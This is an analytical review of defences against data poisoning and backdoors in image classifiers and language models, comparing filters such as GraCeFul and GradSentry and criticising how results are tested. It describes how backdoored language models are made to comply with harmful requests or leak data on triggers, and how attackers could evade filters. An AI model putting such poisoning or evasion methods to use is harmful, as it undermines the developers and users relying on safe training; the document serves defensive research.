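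In tests on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets and three attacks, GraCeFul reduced the attacks' success rate from between 82% and 99% to zero in all 12 settings. Results were similar on Vicuna-7B, a related model. Filtering one dataset took 40 minutes, compared with about four hours for the fine-tuning. The defence depended heavily on which layer the gradients came from, and with those from the first layer, the attacks still succeeded 60% to 99% of the time.

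GraCeFul missed about 11% of the poisoned examples in WebQA, the smallest dataset. The roughly 39 of 340 that remained in the training data evidently weren't enough to create the backdoor. But the method always deletes a cluster, even when the data is clean, and it deletes the wrong one if most of the examples are poisoned.

### Measuring the spread of a gradient with GradSentry

GradSentry scores each example separately, so it doesn't need the poisons to form a cluster. It takes the same output-layer gradient and keeps the first eighth of the rows and columns. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then splits the remaining grid into independent directions. Each direction has a singular value $\sigma_j$, which measures how much of the gradient lies along it. The program takes the 16 largest values and calculates how evenly they are spread:

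$$p_j=\frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_{l=1}^{16}\sigma_l},\qquad \bar H=-\frac{1}{\ln 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}p_j\ln p_j .$$

This is the normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1. If one direction has 90% of the total and the other 15 share the remaining 10% equally, the sum is $0.9\ln 0.9+0.1\ln(0.1/15)\approx-0.596$, and dividing by $-\ln 16\approx-2.773$ gives an entropy of 0.21. If all 16 values are equal, the entropy is 1.

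Poisoned examples tend to have higher entropy. *GradSentry* attributes this to the model learning both the ordinary task and the link between the trigger and the malicious output, which moves the parameters in more directions than learning the task alone.

To set the threshold, the program draws a smooth curve of all the scores. If the curve has one peak near 0 and another near 1, the threshold is the lowest point between them. If there is no clear low point, the program uses 0.7. It removes every example above the threshold, and fine-tuning proceeds on the rest.

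### Results on short questions and answers

The tests used Llama-2-7B, the same four datasets, and four attacks that each poisoned 10% of the examples. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 50% and 99.5% of the time. GradSentry found every poisoned example and reduced the attack success rate to zero in all 16 combinations of attack and dataset. It also found every poisoned example when they made up anywhere from 1% to 90% of the data. GraCeFul did poorly when most of the data was poisoned, as expected from its design.

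The table compares the two filters in these tests. The last two columns show how much data each filter discarded when the data contained no poisons.

| Dataset | Poisons found, GraCeFul | Poisons found, GradSentry | Precision, GradSentry | Clean data lost, GraCeFul | Clean data lost, GradSentry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 89–90% | 100% | 54–58% | 47.5% | 10.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 100% | 99.6–99.8% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
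| CoQA | 99–100% | 100% | 99.2–99.4% | 22.4% | 0.1% |
| NQ | 98–100% | 100% | 95% | 8.3% | 0.6% |

The precision figures follow from the reported F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ and recall $R$ (the share of poisons found) as $F_1=2PR/(P+R)$. For rare-word triggers on WebQA, GradSentry's F1 was 71.5% with full recall, so $P=0.715/(2-0.715)\approx 56\%$. The filter therefore removed about 611 examples, made up of all 340 poisons and about 271 of the 3,061 clean examples (9%).

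This loss hardly affected the model's accuracy, which on WebQA was at most 1.7 percentage points lower than without filtering and in two of the four tests was slightly higher. GraCeFul removed almost no clean examples from the poisoned version of WebQA, but it removed nearly half of the dataset when none of it was poisoned. That makes GradSentry the safer choice for a defender who doesn't know whether there has been an attack.

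### Does the entropy score mostly measure answer length?

Every attack in both papers appends the same sentence about a malicious link to the answer. Clean answers average about five tokens and the sentence adds roughly a dozen, so poisoned answers are several times longer than typical clean ones. The extra length alone could raise their entropy.

The output-layer gradient is a sum with one term for each token that the model learns to predict:

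$$\nabla_W\mathcal L=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-e_{y_t})\,h_t^{\top}.$$

Here $p_t$ is the vector of predicted token probabilities at position $t$, $e_{y_t}$ marks the correct token, and $h_t$ is the model's internal representation. Each term has only one nonzero singular value, so a sum of $T$ terms has at most $T$. If the loss covers only the answer, which is common in fine-tuning, a five-token answer can score at most $\ln 5/\ln 16=0.58$ and an eight-token answer at most 0.75. For three of the datasets, the thresholds that best separated poisons from clean examples were between 0.749 and 0.759.

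A filter that removed long answers might therefore work nearly as well on these datasets. Answer length would also explain the false alarms on WebQA if some of its questions have long lists of answers, since the training prompt asks for all of them. The paper compares GradSentry with four other defences but not with a length filter, so we can't tell how much better the gradient works than length alone.

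Testing two kinds of attack would help settle the question. One would teach the model a short malicious output, such as a single wrong name. The other would poison a dataset whose ordinary answers run to hundreds of tokens, where clean examples might also score high. GraCeFul has a similar problem. The poisoned examples share a fixed sentence, which makes their gradients partly alike, so an attacker who varied the wording could make them harder to cluster.

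The adaptive test of GradSentry doesn't address this. The attacker added two harmless sentences to each input and put the first 50% or 70% of the correct answer before the malicious sentence. GradSentry still found every poison, and the attack's success rate fell from 66–100% to zero. But the attacker didn't change the malicious sentence, which probably makes the poisons detectable. The paper acknowledges that a stronger attacker could choose poisons for low entropy, but argues that this would be difficult because text can't be adjusted gradually. However, an attacker with a short enough output might not need to optimise anything.

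Full results for both filters cover only models of the Llama-2 generation, released in 2023. *GradSentry* also plots entropy for six other models, including Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B. Poisoned examples again have higher entropy, but the paper doesn't report filtering results for these models. The best threshold varied from about 0.70 to 0.80 between models. All six plots use the same dataset and malicious sentence.

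### Paraphrasing and other text augmentation

Text has no exact equivalent of random crops, but a defender can alter the training examples in the hope of removing the trigger. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes several ways to do this, including deleting a character from 30% of the main words, translating each sentence into German and back, and having a language model replace some of the words.

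Gupta and Krishna tested paraphrasing on BERT, a much smaller language model from 2018, against attacks that used rare-word triggers and false labels. The table shows attack success, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Training text | Film reviews | Logical relation between two sentences | Spam detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% (95.3%) | 100% (84.3%) | 99.9% (99.4%) |
| Paraphrased | 35.3% (89.9%) | 11.3% (83.1%) | 19.4% (96.7%) |
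| Unchanged, vote among 100 models (20 for sentence pairs) | 13.6% (88.3%) | 10.0% (79.5%) | 11.8% (96.7%) |

Paraphrasing removed much of the backdoor but more than doubled the errors on film reviews. Some of the attack's remaining success comes from the classifier's ordinary mistakes, which sometimes match the attacker's label without any effect from the trigger. Such mistakes could account for most of the 11.3% success rate on sentence pairs. The vote, a variant of Deep Partition Aggregation, generally protected better than paraphrasing but reduced accuracy by a similar or greater amount. Paraphrasing worked about equally well against the clean-label attack with replaced words.

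Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tried rewriting on more recent models. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters, using five backdoors that made the models comply with harmful requests. The triggers included "BadMagic" and "Current year: 2024". Another language model rewrote each training example before fine-tuning. In the best version, the rewriting model also receives the three most similar examples from a collection of harmless text, along with an instruction to remove anything malicious.

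They also tested poisoning without a trigger, and found that 100 harmful examples among 5,000 weakened the models' refusals in general. Both columns of the table show averages over the four models.

| Training text | Attack success, five backdoors | Harmful requests answered, no trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 74.6% | 69% |
| Plain paraphrase | 41.0% | 62% |
| Rewritten with a safety instruction | 40.2% | 60% |
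| Rewritten with the instruction and harmless examples | 30.7% | 31% |

A plain paraphrase nearly halved the success of the backdoors but barely helped against poisons with no trigger. A faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning, and in those poisons the meaning causes the harm. Even the best version left the models much less safe than before. Llama-3.1-8B answered 2% of the harmful requests before fine-tuning on the rewritten data and 33% afterward.

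The backdoor test was unusually severe, since 400 of the 800 training examples were poisoned. Rewriting might do better against fewer poisoned examples, but Halloran and Bhatt don't report results for that case. Rewriting raised the total running time only from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes, and fine-tuning on rewritten versions of a clean dataset didn't lower average performance on seven standard benchmarks.

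Halloran and Bhatt also prove that showing harmless examples to the rewriting model makes a harmless result more likely. The proof assumes that such examples are more probable when the model is in a "benign" state than in a "malicious" one, and the conclusion follows almost directly from that assumption. The proof doesn't show how much safer the text becomes or whether the trigger disappears.

Paraphrasing a user's prompt when the model is in use can fail to stop a backdoor attack. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested this defence on a model that generates text by filling in masked words, with an emoji as the trigger. The attack still succeeded 95% of the time, while the share of ordinary outputs that passed a quality check fell from 83% to 66%.

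A more promising approach resembles the image defence that trains on simulated poisons. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), the defender adds triggers of their own to 1% of the training data. This reduced attack success to nearly zero for several types of trigger, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed about the same. Adding triggers to less of the data didn't reliably stop attacks whose trigger was a sentence structure or an inserted sentence.

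There is little evidence on mixing as a defence for language models. A program can't average two sentences as it can two photographs, although it can average the sentences' internal representations. We therefore can't infer much about text from the results for CutMix and mixup on images.

### Poisons without a trigger or a fixed answer

Reddy and colleagues point out that GraCeFul and GradSentry look for backdoors that have an explicit trigger and a fixed response, but the insecure code that made their models broadly harmful has neither. Their method compares each training example's gradient with the gradients of known unsafe answers, so it doesn't depend on a trigger.

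They used it to remove the most suspicious 20% of Tulu 3, a large public fine-tuning dataset. They then fine-tuned three small models and attacked them by adding optimised strings of characters to harmful requests. The attack's success rate fell from 48% to 37% on a Qwen model, from 38% to 30% on a Llama model and from 48% to 41% on an Olmo model. When a language model read the text and chose which 20% to remove, the rates were 47% for Qwen, 39% for Llama and 46% for Olmo.

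Gradients therefore provided information that the content didn't. But nobody had deliberately poisoned Tulu 3, and the improvement was modest considering that it required removing a fifth of the data. The defender also needs examples of the unwanted behaviour. Reddy and colleagues used 43,469 unsafe answers, which wouldn't help a defender find poisons that teach some other behaviour.

Ordinary-looking poisons can defeat filters that don't use gradients. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisons, designed to make a model reveal private training data, with 5,040 clean mathematics examples. Most of the filters it tested found none of the poisons, and the best had an F1 of 0.378 and missed more than half. The poisons would be a useful test for GradSentry because they read like normal questions and answers on the right subject, with no malicious sentence to detect.

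### Preference data

After fine-tuning on examples, developers often train a model on preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label showing which is better. An attacker can poison these data by swapping the labels. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier findings that poisoning 0.5% of the pairs was enough to insert a backdoor through DPO, and that swapping 0.3% of the labels could manipulate a model.

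Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, showed why such attacks can be easy to plan. They studied a simplified, log-linear model, in which each answer has a fixed list of features. Let $u$ measure how strongly the model favours the answer labelled better, relative to the model it started from. The DPO loss is $-\ln s(\beta u)$, where $s$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. Let $d$ be the difference between the two answers' features. The gradient is $-\beta(1-s(\beta u))\,d$ with the correct label and $\beta s(\beta u)\,d$ with the swapped one, so swapping changes it by

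$$\beta s(\beta u)\,d+\beta\big(1-s(\beta u)\big)\,d=\beta d .$$

Each swap makes the same change to the gradient at every stage of training, so an attacker can choose a set of swaps whose changes add up to the desired gradient. In gradient matching on images, the attacker instead aligns the gradients at one stage and hopes that the alignment lasts. The result for swaps isn't exact in a full neural network, because its features change as it learns.

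The tests of GraCeFul and GradSentry covered only fine-tuning on examples. An attacker may poison preference data without altering the answers, so a filter would have to detect a wrong judgement instead of strange text. For some tasks, developers can avoid this problem by having a program calculate the reward, for instance by checking whether a mathematical answer is right. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that this leaves no preference labels to poison. An attacker could still interfere if untrusted computers generated the model's answers during training.

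### A small, nearly constant number of poisons

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage, which would make large models hard to poison.

Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained the larger models on more text, up to 260 billion tokens. Each poisoned document began with real text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

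The same pattern held when they continued training an existing model so that a trigger would switch its output from English to German, and when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. In fine-tuning, a given number of poisoned examples worked about equally well whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 clean examples.

These experiments tested only simple behaviours, and a quality filter could probably catch documents full of random tokens. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the safety training that developers usually add.

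Still, a defender can't rely on a growing dataset to dilute the poisons, and a filter has to find nearly all of them if the attacker adds many. If 100 poisoned documents are harmless and 250 are not, a filter that leaves only 100 is good enough. To do that, it must find 60% of 250 poisons, 90% of 1,000 or 99% of 10,000, even though 10,000 documents would be less than 0.01% of the largest model's data. GraCeFul missed 39 poisons on WebQA but still stopped the attacks, perhaps because 39 were too few for the attacks to work.

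False alarms are also a bigger problem at this scale. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training data would contain about 155 million of them. At GradSentry's lowest false alarm rate, 0.06%, a filter would discard 93,000 clean documents to catch 250 poisoned ones. A developer could tolerate that loss, but nobody could check the removed documents by hand. At the WebQA rate, the filter would discard more than 16 million clean documents.

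GraCeFul would almost certainly fail here, because 250 documents out of 155 million wouldn't form one of the two main clusters. GradSentry scores documents separately, but 250 scores wouldn't produce a visible second peak, so it would use its default threshold of 0.7. That value comes from datasets with very short answers, and most long documents might score above it.

Computing time is less of an obstacle. Reddy and colleagues calculated gradients with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used the results to filter data for larger models. At their speed, processing 155 million examples would take about a week on eight high-end processors, or longer if the documents were longer than theirs.

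## How far can the reported results be compared and trusted?

Most of the figures for different defences come from separate experiments, so a lower attack success rate may reflect a weaker attack rather than a better defence. In the tests below, the attacker used gradient matching to poison 1% of CIFAR-10, and the victim trained an undefended ResNet-18 from scratch.

| Limit on pixel changes | Passes through the data | Poisoned datasets | Attack success | Source |
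|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 40 | 100 from a public benchmark | 25% | Yang and colleagues (EPIC) |
| 8/255 | 200 | the same 100 | 45% | Yang and colleagues |
| 8/255 | 80 | 20 | 50% | Liu and colleagues (Friendly Noise) |
| 16/255 | 80 | 20 | 75% | Liu and colleagues |
| 16/255 | 40 | 20 newly made | 90% | Yang and colleagues |

Longer training nearly doubled the attack's success rate on the 100 benchmark datasets. At 16/255, the longer runs had a lower success rate (75% compared with 90%), but the difference is only three attacks out of 20, on different poisons, so it could be chance. A defence that reduced the success rate to 10% would stop three in five of the otherwise successful attacks if the baseline were 25%, but eight in nine if it were 90%.

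An attack's success rate also depends on the victim's network. Schwarzschild and colleagues made their gradient-matching poisons on a ResNet-18. The poisons succeeded 45% of the time when the victim also used a ResNet-18, 25% with a MobileNetV2 and 8% with a VGG11. The benchmark's figure of 26% is the average of the three.

### Some targets are much easier to poison

Success also depends on which image the attacker wants the network to misclassify. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran gradient matching on 100 airplane images, trying each of the nine wrong labels eight times per image. The attack succeeded 79% of the time on average, but it succeeded in all eight trials for 59% of the image-label pairs and in three or fewer for 17%.

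To predict which targets are hard, they trained $M=100$ networks on clean data for $N=40$ passes each and recorded how often the networks classified the target correctly:

$$\text{EPA}=\frac1{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb 1\big[f_{m,n}(x_t)=y_t\big].$$

Here $f_{m,n}$ is network $m$ after pass $n$, and $y_t$ is the target's correct label. They then ran 72,000 attacks on the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring targets in every class. For airplanes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on high-scoring targets and 94% of the time on low-scoring ones. A trained network's final confidence was above 99% for both easy and hard targets, so it didn't distinguish them.

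Some of the easy successes aren't really attacks, because in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of target and label, a network trained on clean data already gave the attacker's label. The score is also more informative about extreme cases than typical ones. Among 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. On TinyImageNet it didn't predict success consistently.

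Two experiments with 20 random targets each can get different results just because one drew targets that were easier to attack. Xu and colleagues recommend that researchers who test an attack report its success on the hardest targets. Testing a defence on the easiest targets would be more informative, since it is most likely to fail to protect those.

### What 20 trials can show

Several defences have a reported attack success rate of 0%, often from 20 trials. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

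$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx 13.9\%\ \text{ for } n=20 .$$

A defence that stopped all 20 attacks in a test might still let through as many as one in seven. If it stopped all 100 attacks in a larger test, that upper limit would fall to about 3%.

Small differences between defences are even less reliable. In Liu and colleagues' test against gradient matching, two of 20 attacks succeeded against the adversarial poisoning defence at its middle setting, and none of 20 succeeded against Friendly Noise. If the two successes were distributed at random among the 40 trials, both would fall on the same defence 49% of the time.

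The published margins of error make these results look more precise than they are. Schwarzschild and colleagues use the standard formula, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/N}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $N$ is the number of trials. For two successes in 20 trials, this formula gives 6.7 percentage points, but Liu and colleagues list 2.0. All the margins for attack success in their comparison match $\hat p(1-\hat p)/\sqrt N$, which takes the square root of $N$ but not of $\hat p(1-\hat p)$. Where no attack succeeded, Liu and colleagues give a "worst-case" error of 5.6 points, but the worst case under the standard formula is 11.2.

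### Two comparisons of many defences

The best way to compare defences is to test them on the same poisons. Yang and colleagues used the 100 benchmark datasets to do this for gradient matching. The table gives attack success, with clean accuracy in brackets. Deep k-NN removes images whose labels disagree with those of their neighbours in feature space.

| Defence | 40 passes | 200 passes |
|---|---|---|
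| None | 25% (92.5%) | 45% (95.0%) |
| Deep k-NN | 21% (91.9%) | not tested |
| Spectral signatures | 17% (90.1%) | 10% (93.0%) |
| Activation clustering | 9% (84.2%) | 11% (90.9%) |
| DP-SGD | 2% (70.3%) | 2% (80.7%) |
| Adversarial poisoning, 25% of batch | 4% (91.5%) | not tested |
| Adversarial poisoning, 50% of batch | 1% (90.7%) | not tested |
| Adversarial poisoning, 75% of batch | 0% (88.0%) | not tested |
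| EPIC-0.1 | 2.7% (90.9%) | 2.3% (92.5%) |
| EPIC-0.2 | 1.3% (89.0%) | 1.0% (89.7%) |
| EPIC-0.3 | 1.0% (87.0%) | 0.7% (87.1%) |

The length of training changes how the defences rank, even on identical poisons. Spectral signatures stops only about a third of the successful attacks after 40 passes over the training data. After 200 passes it stops more than three quarters of them and leaves higher accuracy than any other defence tested at that length. DP-SGD's accuracy is ten points higher after the longer training, so short tests overstate how much it reduces accuracy.

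EPIC is much faster than adversarial poisoning but doesn't clearly protect better in these results. When half of each batch was used for simulated poisons, adversarial poisoning had about the same accuracy as EPIC-0.1 and a slightly lower attack success rate.

Liu and colleagues compared defences against Sleeper Agent, the backdoor attack whose poisoned samples don't contain the trigger. They averaged each figure over 24 poisoned datasets and trained the networks for 40 epochs (85 for Anti-Backdoor Learning). STRIP blends each test input with other images and rejects the input if the prediction hardly changes.

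| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 91.6% |
| Neural Cleanse | 85.1% | 92.3% |
| Strong augmentation | 69.8% | 91.3% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 67.2% | 81.3% |
| STRIP | 62.7% | 92.2% |
| Spectral signatures | 37.2% | 89.9% |
| Friendly Noise, uniform | 34.5% | 90.4% |
| EPIC-0.1 | 23.9% | 89.6% |
| Friendly Noise, Gaussian | 23.0% | 89.9% |
| Friendly Noise, Bernoulli | 21.5% | 89.8% |
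| Activation clustering | 15.2% | 72.4% |
| DP-SGD | 13.1% | 70.0% |
| EPIC-0.2 | 9.1% | 86.2% |

Anti-Backdoor Learning did poorly, as its mechanism would suggest. DP-SGD and activation clustering have poor accuracy, which makes their otherwise strong results less impressive. The results for EPIC-0.1 and the two stronger versions of Friendly Noise are too close to rank.

Some of these figures may not come from the same 24 datasets. Liu and colleagues took most of the rival defences from the Sleeper Agent paper, and their figure for strong augmentation matches that paper's figure for mixup, so they may have copied the older results instead of repeating the tests.

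Both comparisons also come from papers by the same three researchers, Yu Yang, Tian Yu Liu and Baharan Mirzasoleiman, who were testing their own method each time. Researchers usually know how to get the best results from their own method and may put less effort into the others, without intending to be unfair.

The comparison between EPIC and Friendly Noise shows how much settings can matter. In the EPIC paper, EPIC-0.1 began removing images after ten passes and then checked every second pass. In the Friendly Noise paper's comparison on gradient matching, it began after five passes and checked every pass. Its clean accuracy there was 90.0% after 80 passes, lower than the 91.2% it reached after 40 passes in the EPIC paper, even though undefended models become more accurate with longer training. The stricter settings may therefore explain much of the 1.5-point accuracy advantage that the Friendly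 Noise paper reports for its own defence.

### The benchmark of 2020

Schwarzschild and colleagues built their benchmark because tests of attacks were even less consistent than this. The original papers on feature collision and Convex Polytope used 30 and 50 trials per experiment, always on the same pretrained networks. The hidden-trigger backdoor paper included only ten trials with random classes on CIFAR-10.

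The researchers first recreated each attack in its original setting, then changed one condition at a time. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 4% when the victim used a ResNet-18 instead of a smaller, older type of network. The hidden-trigger backdoor succeeded 69% of the time with an 8×8-pixel patch, 33% with a 5×5 patch and 20% with a 3×3 patch.

They also checked whether the usual poison budget is realistic. For each CIFAR-10 class, they looked at the first 100 results of a Google image search and counted how many came from the same source. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 images, depending on the class. An attacker who controls one website might therefore reach about a tenth of one class. In a dataset with 1,000 classes, that is 0.01% of the images, far less than the 1% in most experiments. (An attacker could of course control several websites.)

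The benchmark made later results easier to compare because it provided fixed targets and ready-made poisons. Yang and colleagues therefore used published poisons wherever they could. But poisons made before a defence exists can't be adapted to it, so such a benchmark can't show how well a defence works against attackers who know about it.

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, points out that public backdoor collections such as TrojAI, BackdoorBench and BackdoorLLM change little after release, so researchers can end up tuning defences to old attacks. It proposes annual rounds with new kinds of attack.

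### A review of 183 papers

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed how researchers tested backdoor defences in 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. About 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), and only about 20% on ImageNet. The five most used attacks dated from 2021 or earlier. Most attacks used false labels and visible triggers.

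Fewer than half of the papers reported clean accuracy, and about 5% gave running times. The review's introduction says that researchers almost never test defences against adaptive attackers, but by its own count 58% of the papers considered one. That figure doesn't show how strong the attacks were.

Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with four types of network, five attacks and about 15 defences. They used the default settings in each defence's published code. Many defences that worked on MNIST failed on the larger datasets.

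Anti-Backdoor Learning left average accuracy at 80% on CIFAR-100 and 70% on ImageNet when no images were poisoned. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell to 53% with 5% of the images poisoned and to 18% with 20% poisoned. On ImageNet, it fell to 0.2% or less even when only 0.5% of the images were poisoned. Neural attention distillation reduced ImageNet accuracy to 0.1% with or without an attack. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would also give 0.1%, so the attack success rates of these networks can't be used to judge protection.

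A defence that worked on a large dataset did not always work on a smaller one. Metasift, which looks for a clean subset of the training data, kept accuracy on ImageNet at about 71% and attack success at 1.4% or less, but on CIFAR-100 it left accuracy at only 9% to 13%.

Default settings probably made some defences look worse than they are, as Abad and colleagues acknowledge. A developer would notice that a network no longer worked and change the settings. But someone who doesn't know whether there has been an attack, or what kind, has little to guide the choice of new settings.

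Across ten runs of the same BadNets attack on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them. A single reported run may therefore overstate how well a defence works.

Their recommendations follow from these problems:

- Researchers should publish their code, repeat each experiment and report the spread of the results.
- They should test on easy and hard datasets, on several families of network, and on attacks that differ in how they hide the trigger. Adding more attacks of the same kind is less useful.
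- They should report how long the defence takes compared with ordinary training, and how it affects accuracy when there is no attack.
- Comparisons should use default settings for every defence or give each the same amount of tuning.
- The field should agree on a standard protocol and keep a public list of baseline results, so that each group doesn't have to repeat old experiments. The successful runs in this review alone took more than 170 days of computing.

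They also call for more work on defences that act before or during training, because nearly 60% of those reviewed act on a trained model.

The 183 papers include some on text and other kinds of data, but the experiments used only image classifiers. The experiments covered spectral signatures, Neural Cleanse and the three defences above, but not CutMix, DP-SGD, EPIC or AGPD. The findings are a reason to be cautious about CIFAR-10 results, but they don't show how those four untested methods would perform on larger datasets.

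### Re-tests by other researchers

Defences often perform worse when someone other than their developers tests them, as AGPD did when the developers of a rival filter tested it. Tests by rivals are also biased, as are tests by researchers presenting a new attack, who want the defences to fail.

*Hammer and Anvil* (2025) tested seven defences for federated learning on CIFAR-10 with attacks designed for each one, and broke most of the defences with one or two malicious participants out of 20. According to the paper, most of these defences guard against either small or large manipulations, so an attacker who knows which kind a defence guards against can use the other. These attackers can also manipulate the updates they send, so the result doesn't apply directly to data poisoning.

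For language models, *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested a new poisoning attack against five ways of cleaning the training data. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 56% of the time across four models and four versions of it. Paraphrasing the training text reduced that to 36%, and four filters left it at 48% to 53%. Each figure averages 16 training runs, with standard errors of roughly four to seven points. Paraphrasing therefore probably helped, but the differences between the filters could be chance. The experiments cost several thousand dollars, and the paper gives expense as the reason for not repeating every condition five times.

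### What a sound adaptive test requires

An adaptive attacker has to treat the defence as part of the problem to be solved. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, did this for filters that remove unusual training examples. Their attacker wanted to lower a linear classifier's overall accuracy by adding poisons $\mathcal D_p$ to the clean data $\mathcal D_c$:

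$$\max_{\mathcal D_p}\ L(\hat\theta;\mathcal D_{\text{test}})\quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta L\big(\theta;(\mathcal D_c\cup\mathcal D_p)\cap\mathcal F_\beta\big),\quad \beta=B(\mathcal D_c\cup\mathcal D_p).$$

The set $\mathcal F_\beta$ contains the examples that the filter would keep. The filter's settings $\beta$ depend on all the data, including the poisons, so the attacker can also influence what counts as normal. The victim trains on the examples that pass the filter to get the parameters $\hat\theta$.

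The attackers also placed many poisons close together. A filter that removes examples far from their neighbours will keep such a group, because each poison has the others nearby. Adding 3% poisons raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24%, and a film review classifier's from 12% to 29%, despite the defences. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the same filters. They warn that testing a defence only against basic attacks can give a false sense of security. Grouping the poisons would be an obvious test for EPIC too.

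If the defence changes training, the attacker should apply the same changes, including random noise or crops, while making the poisons. The attacker should also target whatever signal the defence relies on. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) presents a defence that, like Anti-Backdoor Learning, depends on networks learning poisons faster than clean images. To test it, the researchers had the attacker use a stand-in network to design poisons that the victim would learn more slowly, without interfering in the victim's training.

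They also checked that these poisons still worked on a ResNet-18, where the attack succeeded 99.99% of the time. Without such a check, a failed attack may show only that the attacker's optimisation went wrong, as it did in the most thorough attack on PureGen.

The table shows which defences have faced an adaptive attack, and the main weakness of each test.

| Defence | Adaptive attack | Main weakness of the evidence |
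|---|---|---|
| Mixup, CutMix and MaxUp, against gradient matching | run | only 20 trials per setting |
| CutMix, against patch backdoors | none | no trigger designed to survive it |
| Friendly Noise | run for Sleeper Agent, only argued about for gradient matching | too few trials to tell whether adapting helped |
| Adversarial poisoning | run | a better search might find stronger poisons |
| PureGen | run | the most thorough attack failed even without a defence |
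| PUREVQ-GAN | only argued about | no test of the claim that attackers can't get past it |
| DP-SGD, against gradient matching | run | the victim clipped batch averages, not each example's gradient |
| DP-SGD, against patches and trigger words | none | no attempt to design poisons around clipping |
| EPIC | only argued about | no test with grouped poisons |
| AGPD | run | one attack defeated the original version |
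| GAS | run | the attacker was short of computer memory |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | only discussed | no test with poisons that the network learns slowly |
| GradSentry | run | the attacker kept the same malicious sentence |

RAB doesn't need an adaptive test for attacks within its certified limits.

Results from adaptive and non-adaptive attacks should not be ranked together. At a perturbation bound of 16/255, gradient matching succeeded in four of 20 trials against MaxUp, where the attacker had adapted to the defence, and in none of 20 against EPIC-0.2, where the attacker had not. The non-adaptive attack succeeded in one of 20 trials against MaxUp and none against EPIC-0.2, a difference too small to show that either defence is better.
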